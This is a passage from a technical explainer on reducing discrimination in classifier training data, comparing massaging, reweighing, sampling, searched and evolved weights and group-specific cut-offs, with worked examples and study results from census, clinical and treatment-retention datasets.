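| | Medicine, women | Medicine, men | Computer science, women | Computer science, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted before | 120 | 50 | 70 | 360 |
| Change | +40 | −10 | +10 | −40 |
| Accepted after | 160 | 40 | 80 | 320 |
| Rate after | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |

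Local massaging changes 100 labels here, while ordinary massaging would change 220. The 12 points that the choice of programme explains remain in the data.

Medicine now accepts 200 people instead of 170, and computer science 400 instead of 430. Promotions and demotions no longer come in equal numbers within each programme, so the total stays at 600 only because medicine's gain happens to match computer science's loss. Žliobaitė and colleagues think the average suits a lender who accepts everyone above a fixed standard. They acknowledge that a university with a fixed number of places might prefer to keep each programme's recorded rate, which would leave part of the bias in medicine's rate.

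Local preferential sampling uses the same fair rates but deletes and duplicates records near the decision boundary instead of relabelling them. The printed algorithm deletes and duplicates half as many records as local massaging relabels, which appears to be a mistake. In medicine, 20 deletions and 20 duplications would raise the women's rate only to 17.5%, and the corresponding changes would lower the men's to 22.5%, so half the gap would remain. Closing the gap takes 40 of each for the women and 10 of each for the men.

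Reweighing could use the same idea, although the paper doesn't test it. Each record's weight would be the fair rate of its label in its programme divided by the recorded rate of that label for its group in the same programme. An accepted woman in medicine would have a weight of 0.20/0.15 = 1.33.

### How well the local methods work

Žliobaitė and colleagues trained decision trees on the corrected data. On a sample of 15,696 records from Census Income, both local methods reduced the unexplained gap to nearly zero with every explanatory attribute, except for local massaging with family relationship. The methods did less well on 60,420 records from the Dutch census, where sex is harder to predict from the other attributes. Accuracy against the original labels fell by at most 5%.

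Several attributes, such as working hours and experience, often explain a gap together. Dividing the records by every combination of these attributes soon produces groups too small for a comparison, and if each person is in a group alone, there is no gap left to measure. To avoid this, the same paper grouped similar people with a clustering algorithm and used the cluster as the explanatory attribute. With between 5 and 16 clusters, the ordinary methods again overcorrected, while the local ones removed the unexplained gap.

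Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016) got less favourable results in a later test, reported in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release*, that checked many narrow subgroups instead of one overall figure. After local massaging, they still found discrimination in 97 of 376 subgroups of Census Income and in 4 of 12 subgroups of the Dutch census. After local preferential sampling, they found it in 108 and 8. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, since a small subgroup can easily have a gap of a few points. But the overall unexplained gap is an average, so it can be near zero even when subgroups have large gaps in opposite directions.

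Zhang and colleagues show this with another invented university, which accepts women and men at the same overall rate, about 43%, and at practically equal rates within each subject. Dividing the applicants by test mark as well reveals large differences:

| Subject and test mark | Women accepted | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science, low | 30% | 36% |
| Computer science, high | 50% | 40% |
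| Electrical engineering, low | 40% | 45% |
| Electrical engineering, high | 60% | 50% |

Women do worse than men when both have low marks, and better when both have high marks. Local massaging by subject would change almost nothing.

Dividing applicants by the wrong attribute can also create the appearance of discrimination. In a second example, the university treats men and women equally within each subject, but more women apply for the more selective subject. Dividing applicants by test mark alone therefore shows an admission rate 10 points lower for women than for men among both low and high scorers.

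Zhang and colleagues use a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, to decide which divisions are valid. Their test compares men and women who match on every direct cause of the decision except sex. If the gap is below a chosen limit in every such subgroup, it is also below that limit under every other valid division. They take a limit of 5 points from British sex discrimination legislation of 1975. The test requires a correct causal graph, which researchers usually have to estimate from the same data.

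### Which attributes may count as explanations

The size of the unexplained gap depends heavily on which explanatory attribute someone chooses. In the Census Income dataset, family relationship explains much of the difference between men and women, but its values include "husband" and "wife", so accepting it comes close to using sex to explain the gap between the sexes. Žliobaitė and colleagues say that lawyers must decide whether it is acceptable, and more generally that the law or a domain expert must name the explanatory attributes. They left relationship, marital status and occupation out of their clustering experiment because these are too closely tied to sex.

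Opinions differ widely on whether a decision may depend on marital status. It was one of the candidate explanations in the 2011 experiments, where it accounted for much of the gap. *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) instead treats it as a redlining attribute, one that a decision maker has no good reason to use. Any effect of sex on the decision that passes through marital status then counts as indirect discrimination and has to be removed.

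Zhang and colleagues trace each path by which a sensitive attribute can affect a decision. In their example of a bank loan, race may affect the decision directly, through the applicant's postcode, or through income. They count the direct path as direct discrimination and the postcode path as indirect discrimination. They count the income path as explained, because a bank has an objective reason to refuse people who earn too little. They criticise the 2011 split for not separating direct from indirect discrimination. The split assumes that all discrimination in the historical records was direct, so it cannot detect a recruiter who used postcodes to avoid a minority.

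But an explanation can itself result from discrimination. If employers underpay members of a minority, the bank also disadvantages them when it bases its decisions on income. The same can happen at the university with fair staff. Suppose half of the women would have applied for computer science if their schools had not steered them away from it. The university would then have accepted 30% of the women instead of 24%, so 6 of the 12 explained percentage points come from discrimination at school.

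A bank can argue that it did not cause the difference in incomes, and that lending to people who can't repay would harm them. A critic can reply that the loans will still go mainly to the group that discrimination has already favoured. Both may be right about the facts, since they disagree about whose discrimination the correction should undo. Income is a reasonable explanation if the aim is only to stop the decision maker from adding new discrimination. Removing the whole gap may be justified if the aim is also to offset earlier discrimination, in which case the "reverse discrimination" in the earlier table is intended. A causal graph can show which paths exist, but someone has to decide which are acceptable.

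### When one group has more true cases

Some differences between groups remain after accounting for every permitted explanation, because the groups' base rates differ. Ionescu and colleagues simulated this case using data in which every label is correct. They had medicine in mind, where a positive label means that a patient has an illness and a positive prediction may lead to care. Massaging and reweighing therefore treat the group with more illness as "favoured" and lower its rate of positive predictions.

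Each simulated dataset had 10,000 people, 7,000 for training and 3,000 for testing. A person's risk depended on three characteristics unrelated to group and, in most settings, on group membership. Ionescu and her co-authors varied the size of the groups and their base rates, and trained six classifiers with and without reweighing. They repeated the procedure 3,000 times.

The results were worst for a minority with the higher base rate. This group made up a fifth of the population, and 13.5% of its members were ill, compared with 10% of everyone else. With logistic regression, the share of the minority's cases that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 minority members. The other five classifiers also missed more of the minority's cases.

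By the usual measure, however, the model had become fairer. The difference between the groups' shares of missed cases fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. About three quarters of that improvement (74%) came from missing more cases in the minority, and only a quarter from missing fewer in the majority. The published rates imply the following numbers for a population of 10,000:

| Group | Members | True cases | Missed before | Missed after |
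|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 2,000 | 270 | 83 | 99 |
| Majority | 8,000 | 800 | 328 | 311 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,070 | 411 | 410 |

The total hardly changes. Reweighing has in effect moved about 16 missed cases from the larger group to the smaller one.

Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for every classifier and setting, so checking it would not have revealed the problem. For every 10,000 members of the minority, the logistic regression made 154 fewer positive predictions after reweighing. About 82 of these would have been correct and 72 wrong, so the missed illnesses and the avoided false alarms nearly cancel out in the accuracy figure. Patients are still worse off overall if a missed illness does more harm than an unnecessary check.

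### Why the smaller group pays more

As with the shift in log-odds, the smaller group is affected more because its base rate lies further from the overall rate. The distance is

group's base rate − overall base rate = other group's share × difference in base rates

In the simulation, the overall rate is 10.7%. The minority's rate is 0.8 × 3.5 = 2.8 points above it, and the majority's is 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7 points below. The minority's rate therefore has to move four times as far to reach the overall rate.

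The simulations followed this pattern. The table shows what happened to the group with the higher base rate under logistic regression when its size changed:

| Share of population | Base rates | Rise in missed cases | More missed per 10,000 members | Share of the narrowed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.5% against 10% | 6.1 points | 82 | 74% |
| 50% | 13.5% against 10% | 3.6 points | 48 | 42% |
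| 80% | 10% against 7% | 2.0 points | 20 | 15% |

The share of missed cases depends on more than group size. When the groups were equally large and the base rates were 10% and 7%, that share rose by 5.3 points in the group with the higher rate, more than the 3.6 points in the second row. Ionescu and colleagues explain that more of this group's true cases lay near the decision threshold, where a small change in score turns a correct prediction into a missed case.

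Reweighing is working as intended here, since Kamiran and Calders set out to equalise rates of positive predictions. The harm arises when someone uses it to reduce missed cases in one group without noticing that it also lowers the other group's rate of positive predictions. Ionescu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, separate thresholds that equalise the share of missed cases. Kamiran and Calders rule out separate thresholds for other reasons. The effect on each group also becomes harder to predict if a hospital leaves race out of its model.

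### Postpartum depression

The simulations assume correct labels. If doctors overlook many cases in a minority, its recorded base rate is too low, and the same shift towards the overall rate may correct an error. This assumption matters in predicting postpartum depression, where two research teams applied reweighing and moved the predictions in opposite directions.

In *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models* (2021), Park, Hu and colleagues predicted diagnoses using the records of 573,634 women enrolled in Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. After adjustment for other risks, White women's odds of a recorded diagnosis were about twice those of Black women. Reweighing therefore raised the predicted risk of Black women relative to White women. In a logistic regression, the rate of positive predictions for Black women was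 31% of the rate for White women before reweighing and 79% after it. Removing race from the model instead raised it only to 61%.

Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, predicted the results of screening questionnaires instead. Their hospital in Los Angeles screens all mothers after a live birth, so the labels depend less on who gets a diagnosis. Among 19,430 patients, women from racial and ethnic minorities had higher odds of screening positive than non-Hispanic White women, 1.47 times as high on one questionnaire and 1.38 times on the other. Reweighing therefore lowered their predicted risk relative to White women, and the gap in positive predictions fell from 23.8 points to 2.2.

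The true positive rates in the two studies are almost mirror images:

| Label | Minority rate minus White rate, before | After reweighing |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (Park and colleagues) | −19 points | +2 points |
| Screening result (Wong and colleagues) | +18 points | −2 points |

Reweighing nearly closed the gap in both studies, but Wong and colleagues warn that it can introduce a new bias against minorities, whose diagnoses are already missed more often. Four of the authors later worked on the simulations with Ionescu. Even questionnaire results may understate the need, because earlier studies found that low-income Black women reported milder symptoms than others with equivalent diagnoses.

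Evidence from Michigan supports the view that diagnoses are incomplete. Hall, Montoya and colleagues (2026), in *Racial differences in diagnosis of perinatal mood and anxiety disorders*, linked a survey of new mothers to their Medicaid records. Among women who reported symptoms, 44.5% of White women but only 27.2% of Black women had a diagnosis of a mood or anxiety disorder. The difference did not shrink between 2016 and 2020, despite new recommendations to screen everyone. Because the study compares only women who reported symptoms, it provides stronger evidence than a difference in diagnosis rates alone. However, Hall and colleagues acknowledge that a survey of births in seven American jurisdictions found no racial difference in self-reported diagnoses.

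More screening may not make the records complete. *Perinatal depression screening and diagnosis*, which covers 79,992 deliveries in a Midwestern health system, reports that Black, Hispanic and Asian women were more likely than White women to be screened but less likely to receive a diagnosis. These figures don't show how many women in each group had depression.

One hospital system tried to allow for missing diagnoses in the weights. Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for the bedside*, evaluated a model that a New York medical centre planned to use. In its 2019 records, the rate of diagnosed depression among non-White patients was less than half the rate among White patients. The researchers suspected that the records counted treatment rather than illness, so two of their three versions of reweighing used the published rate of one in seven instead of the recorded rate. With a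 risk threshold of 30%, the models gave these results for 2019:

| Model | Cases found | Flagged patients who had a diagnosis | Non-White flagging rate divided by White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with race | 95% | 48% | 0.40 |
| Retrained without race | 94% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Reweighing, recorded rate | 66% | 75% | 0.49 |
| Reweighing, published rate | 71% | 71% | 0.50 |
| Reweighing, published rate, without race | 72% | 70% | 0.47 |

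Reweighing missed far more cases than removing race did, and was no better at equalising the flagging rates. The AUC stayed at 0.96 or 0.97 throughout, so it did not reflect the extra missed cases. Liu and colleagues do not explain why reweighing missed so many more. They chose the retrained model without race, partly because a missed case does more harm than an unnecessary offer of support, and partly because reviewers doubted that clinicians would know how to interpret race as a risk factor.

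The models were also run on records from a wider research network, where White and non-White patients had almost equal rates of diagnosis. The original model was close to parity there, flagging non-White patients 0.93 times as often as White patients. Reweighing with the recorded rate raised this ratio to 1.35, which shows that weights suited to one hospital's gap can create a new gap elsewhere.

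Equal rates of diagnosis don't prove that the records are right, either. A 2026 review, *Racial Disparities in Postpartum Morbidity and Mortality*, cites a study of 655 women in which Black women had more than twice the odds of early depressive symptoms that White women did. Suppose that 20% of Black women and 12% of White women are ill, and that doctors diagnose them at the Michigan rates. The records would then show a diagnosis for 0.20 × 27.2% = 5.4% of Black women and 0.12 × 44.5% = 5.3% of White women. The discrimination score would be almost zero and every weight close to 1, so reweighing would barely change the data, and the model would still treat the groups as equally at risk.

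Weights based on the rate of missed diagnoses would work better. If doctors diagnose 27.2% of ill Black women and 44.5% of ill White women, each diagnosed Black woman would count as 1/0.272 = 3.7 cases and each diagnosed White woman as 1/0.445 = 2.2. Women without a diagnosis would get smaller weights to keep each group at its original size, and the weighted rates would return to 20% and 12%. This method assumes that diagnosed women resemble the ill women whom doctors miss. It also requires an outside source such as the Michigan survey, because medical records alone do not show how many cases are missing.

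## How well the methods perform

In experiments Kamiran and Calders published in 2012, changing the training data removed most of the discrimination from a classifier's decisions and lowered its accuracy slightly. They measured both effects with ten-fold cross-validation. They split a dataset into ten parts, altered nine, trained a classifier on those nine and used it to predict the labels of the unaltered tenth part. They repeated this until each part had been the tenth once, then calculated accuracy and the discrimination score from all the predictions together.

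On the Census Income dataset, an ordinary decision tree had an accuracy of 86.05% and a discrimination score of 16.48%. Preferential sampling lowered the score to 3.32% and the accuracy to 84.3%, a loss of less than 1.8 points. By the formula in the paper's Theorem 2, changing the tree's predictions at random to get the same reduction in discrimination would have lowered accuracy by about 4.2 points.

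Massaging and preferential sampling gave the best combinations of accuracy and low discrimination. Reweighing and uniform sampling did less well, although reweighing kept accuracy high. This is probably because massaging and preferential sampling concentrate on records selected with a ranker, which are often close to the decision boundary, where a small change in the data can reverse a decision. Almost every combination of method and learner did better than deleting sex and the attributes most correlated with it.

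Kamiran and Calders also compared their methods with two contemporary approaches on Census Income. Decision trees whose splits were chosen with discrimination taken into account did about as well, and three adapted versions of naive Bayes did clearly worse. On the Dutch census and on Communities and Crimes, the methods again lowered discrimination considerably with little loss of accuracy. But Communities and Crimes has only 1,994 records. With two groups of equal size and half the predictions positive, the discrimination score would have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so small differences on that dataset are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

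### Biased labels in the test

If the records contain discrimination, so do the test labels, and a model loses accuracy whenever it decides more fairly than the recruiter did.

Take the earlier example of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, in which half of each group deserves a positive label but 100 deserving women have a negative one. Suppose that four classifiers each reproduce a different set of labels exactly:

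| The classifier reproduces | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded labels | 100% | 95% |
| Massaged labels, women promoted at random | 95% | 91% |
| Massaged labels, perfect ranker | 95% | 95% |
| The correct labels | 95% | 100% |

The classifier that copies the discrimination has the highest accuracy on the recorded labels, and the other three tie with one another. On the correct labels, those three make between 0 and 183 errors. Accuracy on the recorded labels therefore measures how many decisions massaging changed, but not whether it changed the right ones.

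Error rates on the recorded labels can also mislead, since the 100 mislabelled women count as false positives when a classifier rightly accepts them. Blum and Stangl show that requiring equal error rates can therefore rule out the best classifier. A classifier cannot use attributes to tell the mislabelled women from deserving women with correct labels, so it can lower the women's false positive rate only by also rejecting some of the correctly labelled deserving women. Requiring only equal true positive rates does not rule out the best classifier. Blum and Stangl prove that both this weaker condition and reweighting recover it if the bias is not too strong.

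To test the methods fairly, researchers need data whose correct labels they know. The tests on bank fraud data and the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues met this condition only because the researchers made or shuffled the data themselves.

### Weights found by retraining

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, tested weights on correct labels too, but they searched for the weights instead of counting records. They assume that whoever assigned the labels tried to be accurate and departed from the correct labels only as far as the bias required. With a standard measure of the distance between probabilities, it follows for demographic parity that

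correct odds = e^λ × recorded odds

where λ is a fixed number for each group. Weights whose ratio of positive to negative is e^λ then make training on the biased labels equivalent to training on the correct ones, apart from some change in the mix of attributes.

Reweighing also multiplies each group's odds by a constant. For the women among the ten job applicants the factor is 2.25, so λ is 0.81. Kamiran and Calders calculate this factor from the labels, whereas Jiang and Nachum find it by trial:

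1. Train a classifier with equal weights.
2. Measure how far each group's rate of positive predictions lies from the overall rate.
3. Raise λ for a group below the overall rate and lower it for a group above, in proportion to the distance.
4. Give the group's positive records the weight e^λ / (1 + e^λ) and its negative records the weight 1 / (1 + e^λ).
5. Retrain, and repeat from step 2 a set number of times.

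Reweighing balances the labels but can still leave the predictions uneven. The search addresses this by adjusting the weights for as long as the predictions are uneven. Each round requires a complete training run, which is trivial for a logistic regression but may be prohibitive for a large network.

For the test on correct labels, Jiang and Nachum used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They picked 20% of the training images at random and changed their labels to 2. They then searched for weights that would make the classifier predict a 2 for 10% of images, the correct share. The table gives accuracy on test images with correct labels:

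| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 97.85% |
| Biased labels, no correction | 88.18% |
| Biased labels, outputs adjusted after training | 89.79% |
| Biased labels, fairness penalty in training | 94.05% |
| Biased labels, searched weights | 96.16% |

The weights recovered more than four fifths of the lost accuracy, even though this noise violates the assumption behind them, which is that bias multiplies the odds of a label by a constant factor. An image of a 7 has no chance of being a 2 but a 20% chance of being labeled 2, and no constant factor turns odds of zero into odds of one to four. Four in five images of a 7 still have the right label, so a classifier goes wrong only if it fits the noise. The weights probably help because a lower weight on the label 2 reduces the influence of that noise.

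The experiment was also easier than correcting real discrimination. The noise was random, the researchers knew the correct share of 2s, and the images had no equivalent of a deprived group. An employer who suspects discrimination doesn't know how many women deserved a job or whether the wrong rejections were random.

### Separate cut-offs after training

Kamiran and Calders rule out setting a different cut-off for each group because this uses the sensitive attribute in each decision. Many developers would take this approach, leaving the training data unchanged and applying the cut-offs to the most accurate model they could train.

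Jiang and Nachum compared their weights with adjustments after training on five standard datasets, using logistic regression. Each cell below gives the error rate on the recorded labels, followed by the gap in points between a group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate:

| Dataset | No correction | Adjusted after training | Searched weights | Searched weights, group withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
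| Census Income | 14.2% / 11.7 | 16.6% / 1.3 | 16.5% / 0.4 | 17.4% / 3.3 |
| COMPAS | 31.5% / 20.5 | 32.5% / 2.0 | 35.4% / 1.6 | 42.6% / 2.6 |
| Communities and Crimes | 11.6% / 42.1 | 32.1% / 6.5 | 30.1% / 1.1 | 30.3% / 0.7 |
| German Credit | 24.9% / 7.7 | 24.9% / 3.5 | 25.2% / 1.4 | 25.2% / 1.6 |
| Bank Marketing | 9.4% / 3.5 | 9.7% / 0.7 | 9.6% / 0.6 | 9.9% / 0.6 |

When the target was demographic parity, the searched weights left a smaller gap than adjusting the outputs on all five datasets, but several of these results are weaker than they look. On Communities and Crimes, where the task is to identify the 30% of communities with the most crime, the weighted classifier was no more accurate than a model that predicts low crime everywhere, which would have an error rate of about 30% and no gap. On German Credit, the error rates are consistent with a test set of 330 people, so the difference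 between 24.9% and 25.2% would be one person. On COMPAS, the weights narrowed the gap by a further 0.4 points but added almost three points of error. When the target was equal true positive rates, adjusting the outputs left the smaller gap on COMPAS and on Communities and Crimes.

The last column is closer to what Kamiran and Calders want, because its classifier is not given each person's group. Withholding the group made little difference on three datasets, but the error rate rose by seven percentage points on COMPAS, and the remaining gap was nine times as large on Census Income.

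As with the COMPAS result, when one method is fairer and another more accurate, the figures alone don't show which is better. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, get round this by dropping the fairness condition from a model trained with a fairness method and choosing whatever cut-offs make it most accurate, a step they call unprocessing. Suppose an ordinary model has 82% accuracy and a gap of 30 points, and a model trained with a fairness method has 80% and a gap of 10. If the second model reaches only 81% after unprocessing, its scores are less informative than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model should be more than 80% accurate when given cut-offs that produce a 10-point gap.

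They applied this to five tasks based on the 2018 American Community Survey, such as predicting income or employment, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each. They measured the largest difference in either true or false positive rate between any two of four racial groups. For each task they trained 1,000 models, using 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of learner and fairness method. They took the model that was most accurate after unprocessing and used separate validation data to set its cut-offs for every size of gap.

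On the test data, this single model with varying cut-offs matched or beat all 1,000 models at every size of gap, within the margin of error. The result held on all five tasks, with two racial groups instead of four, and on a survey of medical spending. Cruz and Hardt trained about 11,000 models in total.

On three of the five tasks in this experiment, a fairness method produced the model that was most accurate after unprocessing. These models were more accurate because their scores were better, but it was the cut-offs applied afterward that made them fair. Setting cut-offs also takes little computing time, whereas exponentiated gradient, which repeatedly retrains a model with changing weights and then mixes the results, took about ten times as long as the ordinary learner.

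Cruz and Hardt did not test massaging or reweighing. They tested two other methods that change the data, one that recodes all the attributes and one that removes correlations with the sensitive attribute, and both gave poor results. Theory suggests that massaging and reweighing would not have beaten the cut-offs either. By a 2016 theorem, if a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, separate cut-offs on those scores are close to the best possible way of reaching equal error rates. Reweighing the training data for a flexible learner that can use group membership has much the same effect as setting separate cut-offs.

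The theorem and the experiments both assume that the recorded labels are correct, so they do not conflict with the MNIST result, where adjusting the outputs of a model trained on wrong labels helped very little. Cruz and Hardt also limit their conclusion to tabular data, not images or text. They left out COMPAS because of problems with how its data were gathered, and German Credit because it has only 1,000 records, dates from 1973 to 1975, and does not reliably show a person's sex. Much of the evidence for other methods, including the searched weights, comes partly from these two datasets.

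### Weights from influence functions

Both reweighing and the search by retraining give the same weight to everyone with the same group and label. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, give each record its own. They use influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one record counted for less, without retraining it. The effect of removing record z on the total loss of group a is approximately

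influence on group a = Σ ∇ℓ(zⱼ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The sum runs over the members zⱼ of the group. The gradient ∇ℓ measures how the penalty for a record changes with the model's coefficients, and the matrix H measures how sharply the total loss curves around the trained model. If the result is negative, removing the record should help the group.

The method trains an ordinary model, calculates every record's influence on both groups, and identifies the records whose removal would help the deprived group more than the favoured one. An optimisation step lowers the weights of these records, in some cases to zero, while limiting the loss of accuracy. The method then trains a new model with the new weights. A simpler version gives all the identified records the same reduced weight.

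This approach needs far fewer training runs than trial and error, but the number of entries in the matrix H is the square of the number of coefficients. A logistic regression with 100 coefficients needs 10,000 entries, and a neural network with a million coefficients needs a trillion. For neural networks, Yang and colleagues therefore calculate influence through the last layer only.

In tests on seven datasets with logistic regression, IFFair was fairer than earlier methods in 254 of 304 comparisons. Such a count gives a tiny advantage the same importance as a large one. The results for a neural network allow a more direct comparison with weights that come from counting. One of the rival methods weights each record by one over the frequency of its combination of group and label. Like reweighing, this brings the discrimination score of the training data to zero, but it also makes half of the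 total weight positive. Each cell gives the discrimination score of the predictions in points, followed by accuracy:

| Dataset | No correction | Counted weights | IFFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | 19.3 / 84.2% | 20.2 / 80.3% | 17.3 / 84.1% |
| COMPAS | 16.0 / 62.0% | 3.7 / 59.2% | 8.4 / 61.7% |
| Communities and Crimes | 43.2 / 81.0% | 32.0 / 74.4% | 38.2 / 79.5% |
| Medical spending | 11.6 / 85.2% | 8.7 / 78.5% | 7.1 / 85.2% |

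IFFair lost almost no accuracy, but it left most of the gap in place on Census Income and on Communities and Crimes. The counted weights lowered accuracy by three to seven points. As with FairBalance, much of that loss on Census Income probably comes from the extra weight on positive labels. Across the seven datasets and four fairness measures, IFFair had the best result for the network in 14 of the 28 cases, and the counted weights had the best result in ten.

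### Weights from a genetic algorithm

*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* describes a genetic algorithm that searches for weights. It starts with 20 random sets, each with one number between 0 and 2 for every combination of group and label. It trains a random forest with each set and measures accuracy and fairness. It then combines the better sets, changes some numbers at random and keeps the best 20 of the old and new sets. Over 50 generations it tries 1,000 sets. Scoring each one by ten-fold cross-validation takes ten trainings, so a run needs about 10,000 trainings, compared with one for reweighing.

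The result is a range of models, some more accurate and some fairer. To compare these ranges, the study plots each model's error against its gap and measures the total area the models cover. Each model covers the rectangle between its point and the corner where error and gap both equal 1. A model with an error of 0.15 and a gap of 0.10 covers an area of 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765. Adding a second model with an error of 0.20 and a gap of 0.02 raises the total to 0.829.

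The study compared evolved weights, Kamiran and Calders' weights and equal weights on eleven datasets, including two on depression after childbirth. The table shows on how many of them the evolved weights did significantly better than both alternatives:

| Measure of performance | Demographic parity | False negative rates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| AUC | 7 of 11 | 5 of 11 |

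Kamiran and Calders' weights were not significantly better than equal weights under either fairness measure. The comparison put reweighing at a disadvantage, because the area measure favours methods that offer many different compromises and reweighing offers only one. To give the fixed weights an equal number of attempts, the study trained each forest 1,000 times with different random numbers, but this varies the result much less than changing the weights does.

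Adding a model that nobody would want can also increase the area. Suppose that 60% of the labels are positive and a method produces only one model, with an error of 0.20 and a gap of 0.30. The area is then 0.56. A model that accepts everyone has an error of 0.40 and no gap, and adding it increases the area to 0.74. A genetic algorithm can find such a model by reducing the weight of negative labels to nearly zero, which may explain part of its advantage under demographic parity.

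The study gives a related example with two people in group A and four in group B. At first the model accepts nobody in A and three people in B. After the weights are changed, it accepts nobody in A and one person in B. Accuracy stays at 67% and the gap falls from 75 points to 25, but nobody in A benefits and a deserving member of B is now rejected. Kamiran and Calders' condition on the overall share of positive predictions would exclude this solution.

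### Predicting who stays in opioid treatment

Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, compared reweighing with cut-offs in models that predict which patients will stop medication treatment for opioid addiction early. Many patients do, and clinics have too few staff to follow up with everyone. The researchers used records of 366,825 treatment episodes in American outpatient clinics from 2015 to 2019. They trained four kinds of model, each ten times with different random splits of the data.

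All four models wrongly flagged Black patients much more often than White patients. The table shows the gap in false positive rates, in points:

| Learner | No correction | Reweighing | Exponentiated gradient | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Random forest | 25.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Gradient boosting | 26.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Neural network | 28.3 | 4.3 | – | 19.9 |

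The gaps without correction are far larger than the difference in the records, where 60% of Black patients and 53% of White patients dropped out. The published rates imply that the logistic regression flagged about 75% of Black patients and 47% of White patients. The models predict poorly, with AUCs between 0.66 and 0.69, so many patients probably have scores close to the average of 54%, just above a cut-off of 50%. A modest difference in scores between the groups is then enough to move many patients across the cut-off.

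The gap that reweighing leaves depends on how well the model separates true cases from the rest. These models barely separate them, which also helps explain why reweighing worked so well here. But the gap narrowed partly because White patients got more false positives. With logistic regression, the false positive rate fell from about 65% to about 42% for Black patients and rose from about 35% to just over 40% for White patients. A false positive here leads to unnecessary follow-up and takes staff time away from other patients.

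Separate cut-offs left the smallest gap for three of the four models, as Cruz and Hardt's results would suggest, but did badly with the neural network. In predicting who would stay for more than 180 days, the cut-offs slightly widened the network's gap between Black and White patients, to 14.9 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the network's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves little room for adjustment. That can't be the whole explanation unless many patients have practically identical scores, since a cut-off can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Reweighing was more consistent across the models. The researchers consider it a reasonable first choice when a clinic can retrain its model, and suggest separate cut-offs for models it can't change.

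Results for age depend on the measure. Reweighing reduced the difference in false positive rates between patients over 55 and younger patients for logistic regression and the random forest. It raised the difference from 5.3 to 7.5 points for gradient boosting and from 4.4 to 7.4 for the neural network. When Wang and colleagues instead divided the lowest rate among three age groups by the highest, reweighing brought all four models closer to equality.

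The labels in this study may not be neutral either, because they depend on the reason for discharge that the clinic records. A patient who stops coming counts as a dropout, but one whom the clinic dismisses for breaking its rules does not. If clinics describe similar departures differently for Black and White patients, equal error rates on these labels would not mean equal error rates in predicting who actually drops out.

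## Group data and the law

Massaging and reweighing both require knowing which group each training record belongs to. Many organisations never recorded this information, and the law may limit what they can collect or how they can use it.

One option is to estimate the missing groups, for instance from surnames and addresses. Wrong estimates weaken the correction. Suppose that 30% of 1,000 women and 50% of 1,000 men have positive labels, and that the estimate is wrong for a random 10% of each sex. The estimated groups then have positive rates of 32% and 48%, a gap of 16 points instead of 20. Reweighing closes that gap, but the weighted rates of the actual women and men are 36.3% and 43.7%, so 7.4 points remain. For two groups of equal size and a share e of wrong estimates,

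remaining gap ≈ original gap × (1 − (1 − 2e)²)

Errors in estimating people's group membership weaken reweighing in two ways. They hide part of the gap between the groups, and they give some people the other group's weights. If a quarter of the estimates are wrong, about three quarters of the gap remains after reweighing.

Massaging would change 80 pairs of labels in this example instead of 100. If it chose at random from each list, it would promote about 74 women and 6 men and demote about 75 men and 5 women, leaving a gap of 6.2 points. Real errors are rarely random, and if a model mistakes successful women for men more often than it does other women, the estimated gap will be too large.

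### A few records with known groups

An organisation may know the group of a small sample. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Iyer (2021), in *Fair Machine Learning Under Limited Demographically Labeled Data*, tested this on Census Income by hiding the sex of most people in the training data. They trained a model on the remaining records to guess the sex of everyone else, reweighed the data and trained a logistic regression that did not use sex as an input. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of positive and negative cases that the classifier gets right:

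| Training records with known sex | Gap in positive predictions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30.3 points | 82.2% |
| All | 19.9 points | 81.9% |
| 10% | 17.8 points | 81.4% |
| 1% | 20.9 points | 81.5% |
| 0.5% | 22.1 points | 82.0% |
| 0.25% | 26.6 points | 82.3% |
| 0.1% | 25.4 points | 82.1% |

Reweighing worked almost as well with 1% of the records, or about 200 people, as with all of them. With about 20 people, it achieved nearly half of the full reduction. A method that uses no group data and instead gives more weight to records the classifier predicts badly left a gap of 28.9 points.

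The gap was smallest with 10% of the records. Ozdayi and colleagues suspect that some noise in the guessed groups helps the model generalise. Another possible reason is that the guesses come from the same attributes the classifier uses, so the weights act on differences in its inputs.

Census Income is an easy case because the values "husband" and "wife" reveal many people's sex. On Bank Marketing, with customers split into two groups at age 25, reweighing lowered the gap from 21.2 points to 13.0 when 10% of ages were known, but only to 20.6 when 0.1% were known. The method without group data lowered it to 19.3.

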